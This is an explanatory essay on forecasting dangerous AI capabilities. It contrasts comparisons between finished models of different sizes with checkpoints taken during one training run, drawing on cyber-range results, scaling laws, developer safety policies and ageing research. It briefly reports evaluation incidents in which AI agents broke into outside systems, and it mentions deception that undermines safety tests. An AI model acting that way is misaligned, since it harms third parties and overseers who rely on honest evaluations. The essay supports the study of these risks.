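# Comparing model sizes and following a training run: what each shows about dangerous AI capabilities

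## Model sizes, checkpoints and the question at issue

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities over weeks or months of training. Researchers can study this process by comparing finished models of different sizes, or by saving copies of one model during training, called checkpoints, and testing each copy. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as autonomous network intrusion or help with biological weapons. Forecasters who want to know when AI will reach such a capability often have only finished models to work with. Comparing these shows how the capability differs between weaker and stronger models, but whether it also shows how the capability develops within a single training run depends on facts about training that the comparison leaves out.

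A recent result has this form. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in eleven, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault.

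Zorz (2026) describes the conditions in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Each model started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login credentials for it. AISI gave it only one goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research domain. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. Several things made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. A setup error in a router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer hosts. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they explain less of the gap between the models, since Sol failed on the same range.

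AISI compared finished models, so the result doesn't show when during training Astra became able to break into such a network. Astra's score would be the same whether it gained the ability halfway through training or only in the last few days.

### The vocabulary of a training run

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training sets. A model's size is its number of parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the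 probability the model gave it, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the same quantity with the logarithm undone (10 in this example).

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader's scores guide the updates. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can work on a network for two days.

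Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For pretraining, it is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. About two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has used about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and so has a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. But if the developer plans to train the larger model on 100 billion tokens, it is only halfway through training. The two models then match in compute but differ in size and in how far along they are, and these differences cause much of the difficulty of comparing models.

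A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. The learning-rate schedule is the plan for raising and then lowering the size of each update over a run. Updates are therefore usually still large in the middle of a run, which can lower the scores of a checkpoint saved then.

A training run depends partly on its seed, the random numbers that set the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected losses from 485 pretrained models and estimated that loss varies unpredictably by up to about 4% between starting points. If two models have been trained only once each, a difference in loss smaller than this may be due to chance.

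Developers often train a model family, meaning models of several sizes that share largely the same data and methods. Choshen and colleagues define a family more strictly, allowing its members to differ only in their number of parameters and of training tokens. A run's recipe is everything else the developer chooses, including the data mixture, the architecture, the optimizer that computes the updates, and the schedule. Astra and Sol have different recipes. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment improvements from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Sol is therefore neither a smaller version nor an earlier stage of Astra, and the AISI result mixes the effects of scale with those of the changed recipe.

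For cleaner comparisons, researchers use checkpoint suites, which are sets of models trained to be comparable and published with many checkpoints each. Pythia appears most often. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes it as a suite of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, with 154 checkpoints per model. Five of the smaller sizes also have nine more runs each with different seeds. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses these runs to get ten models per size, where most studies have one.

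### Two comparisons and their graphs

A cross-size comparison tests different models, usually each at the end of its own training, and plots their scores against parameters or compute. Each point on the graph is a different model, so the line the analyst draws through the points does not show how any single model developed.

A within-run trajectory is a series of scores from one model, measured as it trains. The horizontal axis shows tokens or training steps, and each point is the same model at a different moment. The line shows how the model's scores changed, with gaps wherever nobody saved or tested a checkpoint.

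Graphs of dangerous capabilities nearly always compare different models, often with release date on the horizontal axis instead of size. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots success on cyber tasks in this way. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated, as of February 2026, that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This doubling time describes a succession of models and does not imply that the length of the tasks a single model can complete doubles every 4.7 months during training, or at any other fixed rate.

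Researchers who have checkpoints tend to keep the two comparisons separate. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) treats size and duration of training as different ways to vary a model's "development". It uses 13 models to study size and ten checkpoints of a single seven-billion-parameter model to study duration. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) likewise follows four Pythia models through training to complement its results on final models, and adds that this part measures only association, because nobody intervened on the training.

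A formula for the loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 and Choshen and colleagues fit to their collection, makes the difference exact. Apart from notation it reads

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate for each family. Within a run *N* stays fixed, so only the last term shrinks. In a comparison of sizes on equal data only the middle term shrinks, and if the larger models also got more data, both do. The two graphs thus track different terms even when both are graphs of loss. There is a further complication. The formula makes no distinction between a checkpoint after *D* tokens and a model of the same size whose training was planned to end at *D* tokens. Choshen and colleagues note that such models generally differ and that current theory does not predict how. They nevertheless found that using checkpoints greatly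 improved their estimates; in the OLMo family they predicted the loss of a seven-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of a model with one billion. This is encouraging for loss. It leaves open whether particular abilities behave as well.

A small finished model sometimes resembles an early stage of a large one. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined checkpoints of OPT, a family of models from Meta with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Early in training, models of every size came to give higher probability to grammatical sentences with false content. The small models stopped there, while the larger ones eventually learned to give such sentences lower probability. For this behaviour, comparing only the finished models would have shown roughly the order of events in a large model's training, but not when the large models began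 to lower those probabilities.

Evidence of this kind comes mostly from small models and harmless tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows nine models, chosen partly for their size and the density of their checkpoints, with about 20 checkpoints each. The largest has 13 billion parameters. Much less has been published about dangerous capabilities in the strongest models. One exception is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that outsiders tested in two versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the weaker version as an early internal checkpoint and the stronger as the one Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network easier than Zero Energy, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah,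 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a range called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10.

The improvement on The Last Ones is, by itself, weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would still favour the newer one by at least this much nearly one time in five, given nine successes in twenty attempts between them. The results on Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered make it much more likely that the difference is real. Still, two checkpoints are very few for following a training run, and the label "early" doesn't specify how far into training a checkpoint was taken.

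### Endpoint, timing and shape

Someone who asks how AI's ability to break into computer networks will develop may be asking any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is what the next model will be able to do when it is finished. Comparisons between finished models address this most directly, and developers rely on them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists comparing a new model with previously evaluated ones among the common ways to judge risk. The choice of test still matters. Before Astra, results on Zero Energy would have been all failures, leaving a forecaster no trend to extrapolate.

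Another question is when, during its training, the model will become able to do it. The answer is a point in the run, such as a number of tokens or a stage of reinforcement learning, and even a perfect forecast of the finished model's ability would not provide it. For example, two runs could both end with a model that succeeds in 60% of intrusion attempts, even though the success rate reached 50% by the halfway mark in one run and stayed near zero until the last tenth of the other. A comparison across model sizes would give the two finished models the same score on this measure.

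The remaining question is whether the path will be gradual or sudden. The jump from never to always on Zero Energy looks sudden, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security-testing company Irregular, reports graded results for the same pair, Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top tier. So the all-or-nothing pattern is at least partly a property of the test. Even a real leap between two finished models would not show whether capability rose suddenly during either training run. Astra's score could have climbed steadily through months in which nobody outside OpenAI was measuring it. Likewise, final scores could rise evenly from model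 to model even if there was an abrupt jump during every run.

The timing of a dangerous capability matters because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that after several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which implies that such activities were already under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, before the model's release. Astra may have gained the capability well before OpenAI reached its conclusion in August.

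Models have also caused harm during development and testing. OpenAI describes an incident, which did not involve Astra, in which agents running a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems. Meta disclosed a similar case in August 2026, in which a model still in development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press report on the congressman's website.

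The Frontier Model Forum reasons that misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide deployment, so developers can deal with it closer to release. It says that other risks may arise earlier, namely autonomous action, deception that undermines the tests themselves, and abilities that a sophisticated thief of the model's parameters could use. For these, the date on which a developer notices the capability matters a great deal. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after determining, on 7 August, that the model might be Critical. If Astra had the ability before that date, it had it while the monitoring was narrower.

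## How dangerous-capability forecasts are built from comparisons between models

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so forecasts about the next model must extrapolate from existing ones. Developers can train small models for this purpose, researchers can pool public models, and forecasters interested in timing can order the best models by release date. In all these cases, most of the data points are finished models, which limits what the forecasts can show about a single training run.

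### Ladders of small models

A developer planning a large run can first train several small models with the same recipe and extrapolate upwards. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They built a "ladder" of 16 small models by training each of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. The extrapolation is still long, because the larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

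The prediction takes two steps. In the first, Bhagia and colleagues fit the formula for loss given earlier, with its terms in *N* and *D*, but apply it to a narrower quantity that they call task loss. Task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer to a test question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second step converts task loss, *L*, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

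accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

They estimate *a*, *b*, *k* and *L*₀ separately for each test. Weak models have a high task loss and do no better than guessing. As task loss falls, accuracy climbs quickly, until strong models get nearly everything right.

The method predicted both targets' accuracy to within two points on four of eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects. Across all eight tests, it missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. When the researchers skipped the task-loss step and predicted accuracy directly from *N* and *D*, they missed by more than 30 points on average.

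They also looked for a way to tell in advance which tests they would predict poorly. For each of ten tests, they measured how much the task loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. This fluctuation correlated with the error in predicted accuracy at *r* = 0.82. Without one test, Winogrande, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.33, so the fluctuation is a weak warning sign.

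A ladder is the best controlled of these methods for predicting what the finished model will be able to do, because the recipe stays almost the same from the smallest model to the target. It is not suited to predicting when during a run an ability will appear, because the data for the first step come from the ends of runs, after each model had completed its own learning-rate schedule. If one fixed *N* at 7 billion in the formula and plotted the predicted accuracy for every *D* up to 4 trillion tokens, the plot would look like a within-run trajectory, but each point would describe a model whose developer meant to stop there. Bhagia and colleagues accounted for this in their own check. The 7-billion-parameter run had stopped before its schedule finished, so they trained the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate before comparing it with the prediction.

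The second step does use evidence from within runs. The researchers fit the S-curve to about 1,400 points, nearly all of them intermediate checkpoints of the 16 ladder models. They found that, on these tests, a checkpoint tended to be about as accurate as a finished model with the same task loss. This agreement looks somewhat closer than it is, because they smoothed the scores and discarded the first tenth of each run, and it covers only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

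A more basic difficulty is that small models don't have dangerous capabilities. Even an ordinary exam format can be too hard for the small models in a ladder. Bhagia and colleagues scored their models by which full answer they assigned the highest probability, because the ability to choose among lettered options appears only at several billion parameters. A 1.3-billion-parameter model has no realistic prospect of taking over a simulated company network, and the S-curve couldn't be fitted to 16 scores of zero. A developer could instead measure the probability each small model assigns to the transcript of a successful attack. That would provide some data for the first step, but the developer would still lack a way to convert those probabilities into a success rate.

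### Pooling public models

Building a ladder requires the target model's recipe and the means to train with it. Outsiders usually have neither, but they can test models that others have released. These models are hard to compare on one graph because some recipes produce much more ability than others from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, then using that measure to predict performance on the task of interest.

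They began with the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. To these they applied principal component analysis, a technique that replaces many correlated columns of numbers with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation. The leading sum, which they call PC-1, is roughly a weighted average of all the tests and explains nearly 80% of the variation between models. With two more, one emphasising mathematical and coding tests and the other programming, the share rises to about 97%. Three numbers thus describe each model almost as well as its full list of scores. If *S* stands for these numbers, *C* for training compute and *p* for the success rate on some harder task, the method assumes, up to a change of sign, that

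*S* ≈ θ_f log *C* + ν_f

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ β·*S* + α

The subscript *f* marks constants that belong to one model family. A family with an efficient training recipe gets a higher *S* from the same compute. The constants β and α are the same for all families, so one curve can be fitted to about a hundred models with different training histories.

The logarithm on the left of the second relation produces the S-shape. Increasing it by one unit raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a success rate of 1% to only about 2.7%. Steady growth in *S* can therefore leave the success rate near zero for a long time before it climbs rapidly.

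Within model families, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (*R*² above 0.9). Ruan and colleagues then tested whether weaker models could be used to predict the performance of stronger ones. They accurately predicted several abilities that others had described as emergent, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on two collections of multi-step tasks, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 result is the relevant one for dangerous capabilities, since a network intrusion is also a multi-step task. It suggests that cheap question-and-answer tests can help predict performance on such tasks.

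A forecaster who knows a finished model's scores on easy tests can estimate its score on a hard one. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained also requires θ_f and ν_f for its family, which can't be estimated until someone has tested the family's first members. Applying the slope θ_f to a single training run is also a problem, because the slope comes mostly from families such as Llama 2, whose members have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saw similar amounts of text. It therefore measures the effect of adding compute through size, whereas a run adds compute through tokens. The relation between *S* and the harder task may carry over better. A forecaster could run the easy tests on a checkpoint, work out *S* and predict the success rate on the harder task, which would give an early warning that takes little compute. However, Ruan and colleagues fit their relation to finished models, and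 a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining hasn't yet had the post-training that makes a model usable as an agent.

### Forecasting the best agent by date

Developers usually keep even the compute secret for their strongest models, but the release date is public. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) studied how useful that date is for forecasting. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They wanted to predict the best score that any model would have reached by a given date, whereas Ruan and colleagues had predicted the scores of models in general.

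They compared six methods. Each starts from either the release date or the training compute, which they first adjust for models trained on more data than is efficient. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly from this input with an S-curve. The others use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The general measure is either PC-1 or a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses side by side and choose the better one. The straight line is fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier (or smaller) model had beaten.

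Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on past models by sorting 38 of them by release date and dividing them into four groups. They fit each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fit it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a benchmark.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
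|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was thus off by about eight points out of a hundred. Release date did surprisingly well, given that in a separate test over all 38 models it predicted individual models' scores less well than compute, Elo or PC-1. The difference is probably because models released in the same month vary greatly in size, while the performance of each month's best model changes more smoothly. The comparison is also shaky because few models are ever at the frontier and some test periods covered only two months. The backtest therefore provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

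For their actual forecasts, the researchers predicted Elo ratings from dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. They made two versions. In the low-elicitation version, every model used the same simple tools. The high-elicitation version added the best results from public leaderboards, where people had tuned the tools and prompts to the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fixed about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. For January 2026, the researchers predicted SWE-bench Verified scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%. Their forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, was 0.73 on a scale where human experts score 1.

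The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast. The forecasts for Cybench were probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a well-equipped agent to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting that April, but Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises when given 30 attempts at each. Thirty attempts make a test much easier, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the researchers had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they fit their curves mainly to models from before long reasoning at inference became common.

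A forecast of this kind predicts what finished models will be able to do by a given date. That date refers to a model's release, which comes after the training run and any internal use by the developer's staff. The forecast also cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from the effects of better recipes and better post-training, because all three advanced together over time.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

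All three methods use some smooth intermediate quantity. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is useful by tracing how the smoothness disappears between a model's probabilities and its score on a multiple-choice test.

The researchers started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write. Then they considered only the answers on offer and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, they marked the question right if the correct answer had the highest probability, and wrong otherwise. After each step, they checked how closely each question's result still followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the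 start. Only about 40% did after the rescaling, and marking the answers right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It is right if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong answer 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster must therefore predict this split as well as the probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because shifting probability from one wrong answer to another changes whether the model is right only if one of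 them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

The same pattern appears within a training run. The study's five model families include Cerebras-GPT, which contributes only finished models of seven sizes, and LLM360, which contributes 13 checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model. The correlations weakened in much the same order across families, so a developer who follows a single model through training should also expect accuracy to be less regular than loss.

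This seems to conflict with the success of the model ladders, which predict accuracy from the correct answer alone. Both findings can hold, because a ladder fits the average relation for one test and one recipe, and its S-curve can reflect a stable pattern of wrong answers. Bhagia and colleagues also tried an intermediate loss that takes the wrong answers into account, which helped on some tests, but on MMLU the error for the 7-billion-parameter target rose from 1.3% to 18.3% of the true score.

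An intrusion test has no list of wrong answers, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it directly. But it is also scored as success or failure, which discards most of the information in the model's probabilities. How much such scoring explains apparently sudden gains is a separate dispute.

### Decisions that rest on these comparisons

The practical case for comparing models is strong. A planned run has no checkpoints, so whoever must decide whether to start it, or how much security to pay for, has only other models to go on. A ladder uses about a hundredth of the compute of the run it predicts, and Ruan and colleagues found that testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models is enough for many predictions. Several of the methods have also done well in backtests on finished models, which most safety rules are about.

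The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, depended on an extrapolation of this kind. It called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and the point at which a capability would become dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not give confident predictions of that sort, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It thought the risk was minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. A comparison between finished models can support this belief only for the next finished model.

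The 2024 revision dropped the buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that revision called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were additional computation. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

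Such a rule can take effect in the middle of a training run. If a new model will use 16 times the effective compute of the last one tested, it passes the fourfold mark a quarter of the way through. Testing that checkpoint gives the developer direct evidence of its abilities. Inferring them from a smaller, finished model with the same effective compute requires assuming that the two have the same abilities.

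Under the current version of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping, so the policy permits inference from one model to another. A model still in training doesn't trigger these reporting duties, however capable it has become, because they apply only to models that the public or Anthropic's staff are already using.

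One of the policy's thresholds is a comparison between models. Anthropic will consider its models capable of automating AI research if, among other conditions, AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest progress it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring growth of about 81-fold. A developer could establish such a doubling only from a series of models, not from a single training run.

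OpenAI's rules depend more on the stage of development. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability must have safeguards before deployment, but one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. So OpenAI needs to know when during development a model acquires a Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI learned from tests of Astra itself that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework, most of which goes back to 2023, and adding stronger monitoring throughout development.

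Two later OpenAI documents tie safety work to particular points in a model's life. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release. During research, the main protection is containing the model in an isolated environment. Alignment tests and close monitoring begin when staff use the model, and protection against large-scale misuse begins when it is released. Containment is useful during research because it doesn't depend on correctly forecasting when a capability will appear.

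The law relies more on compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. A model with 200 billion parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, possibly well before the end of its training run. A compute threshold makes it clear when the law starts to apply, but models trained differently with the same number of operations can have very different abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with both laws, uses the legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

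The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, is more flexible. Under the Code, developers should run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute or stage of development, for example. The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer has to compare the two models' capabilities to claim this, so the Code explicitly allows some inference from a similar model.

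OpenAI has since suggested a trigger based on loss. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to agree on successive limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Developers would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model had reached a limit. They can measure perplexity at any checkpoint, so reaching a limit could halt a run partway through. They would have to rely heavily on the other tests, however, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that even close tracking of how well a model predicts the right answer leaves its score uncertain.

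## What research on ageing learned from comparing people and from following them

Researchers on ageing have long had to choose between comparing different people and following the same people over time. A cross-sectional study, the quicker method, tests people of different ages at about the same time, while a longitudinal study tests the same people again as they grow older. Sánchez-Izquierdo and Fernández-Ballesteros recount in *Cognition in Healthy Aging* (2021) that Francis Galton assessed about nine thousand people aged 5 to 80 in the late nineteenth century and argued that comparing people of different ages mixes up age with generation.

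### How age groups can differ when nobody has changed

Someone who was 70 in 2010 grew up in the 1940s and 1950s, and someone who was 30 grew up in the 1980s and 1990s. They are separated by forty years of change in schooling and medicine as well as forty years of ageing. People born around the same time form a cohort, and a cohort effect is a difference between cohorts that comes from their different histories rather than their ages.

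The best-known example is the Flynn effect, the rise in average intelligence-test scores from one generation to the next during the twentieth century. It is named after the political scientist James Flynn, but the psychologist K. Warner Schaie (2011) regards Flynn's work as a rediscovery and says that he and the sociologist Norman Ryder had introduced cohort effects into their fields in 1965. If scores rise by three points per decade of birth and no adult ever gains or loses a point, 70-year-olds on any given day will score 12 points lower on average than 30-year-olds. A graph of score against age will slope downwards even though no one's score has fallen.

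Researchers can't remove this effect with one standard correction. Schaie, Willis and Pennak's *An Historical Framework for Cohort Differences in Intelligence* reviews a controversy over whether successive cohorts have gained or lost ability, and uses Seattle data to show that the pattern differs between mental abilities.

Deaths distort the comparison too. Suppose half of a generation scores 90 on a test and half scores 110, and nobody's score ever changes. If half of the low scorers and none of the high scorers die before the age of 80, the survivors' average is about 103, up from 100, and a cross-section would suggest that people improve with age. Real deaths can be highly selective. Sánchez-Izquierdo and Fernández-Ballesteros describe a study of people over 90 that first rated how successfully each participant was ageing. Of those who died before the follow-up 6 to 14 months later, 90%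 came from the group with the worse rating. Selective survival makes old people look better and the Flynn effect makes them look worse, so even the direction of the combined error is hard to guess.

### Age, date and year of birth

Some events affect everyone at once. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines period effects as changes that come with calendar time. They may be sudden, like the deaths in a famine, or gradual, like the benefits of improving public health.

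A person's age is the year of measurement minus the year of birth, so no study can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. Schaie set out the consequences in 1965. As Ghisletta explains in *Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research* (2025), each simple design holds one of the three constant and cannot separate the effects of the other two. To see how, suppose that a score changes by *a* points for each year of age, by *p* points for each calendar year, and by *c* points for each later year of birth.

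| Design | What stays fixed | Change per year that it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional (different ages, one date) | Date | *a* − *c* |
| Longitudinal (same people, several dates) | Year of birth | *a* + *p* |
| Time-lag (same age, several dates) | Age | *p* + *c* |

In a cross-section, someone who is a year older was also born a year earlier, so *c* is subtracted. The time-lag slope always equals the longitudinal slope minus the cross-sectional one, so the three comparisons give only two independent measurements for three unknowns, however many people take part.

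Suppose scores in a cross-section fall by half a point per year of age, but people who return for later tests score the same as before. Ageing may have no effect, with each birth year scoring half a point higher than the one before (*a* = 0, *p* = 0, *c* = 0.5). Or ageing may lower everyone's score by half a point a year while improving conditions raise it by the same amount (*a* = −0.5, *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0). Both explanations predict the same score for every person at every date, as does any mixture of the two, so the scores alone can't show whether ageing has an effect.

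*Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general rule that raising *a* and *c* by any amount and lowering *p* by the same amount leaves the fit to the data unchanged. This problem affects only straight-line trends. If people of all ages suddenly do worse in one year, for instance, an analyst can separate that dip from the effects of age and cohort.

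Schaie proposed six decision rules for working out the three effects from studies that combine the simple designs. Masche and van Dulmen report in *Advances in disentangling age, cohort, and time effects* (2004) that Adam proved these rules wrong in 1978, and that any result is compatible with an unlimited number of combinations of the three effects. An analyst can still get a definite answer by imposing a constraint, such as setting one effect to zero, but the answer then depends on the constraint. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*, which deals with autism and other childhood disorders, mentions one study that used such a constraint. A critic pointed out that the same method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

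Age, date and birth year stand in for other causes, and Masche and van Dulmen recommend measuring those causes themselves. They compared surveys of young Germans from 1991 and 1996, with 6,105 participants aged 13 to 29. Parents gave their children less emotional help as the children got older, partly because the children were leaving home. Leaving home, unlike age, can't be calculated from the date and the year of birth, so researchers can estimate its effect separately. This approach requires a theory about what the causes are, which the survey data alone could not provide.

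### The faults of following people

A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so the changes it finds can't be due to differences between cohorts. But the effects of anything else that happened between tests are counted as ageing. In a study that tested people in 2018 and again in 2021, the effects of the pandemic would be counted as the effects of three years of ageing.

People who are tested repeatedly also get better at the tests through practice. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* cites the Duke longitudinal studies, in which some adults took the same intelligence scale as many as 11 times. It argues that such practice hides real declines in reasoning and speed, and that the declines look even smaller when low scorers drop out.

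Dropout can be severe. In the study of people over 90, 11% died before the follow-up and another 34% dropped out, leaving 55%. Ghisletta notes that those who stay in such studies often have better health, more money and higher test scores than those who leave. Researchers can recruit fresh random samples along the way, or use statistical methods that account for who left. Researchers running long studies also sometimes replace an old test with a newer one, and then cannot compare the scores directly.

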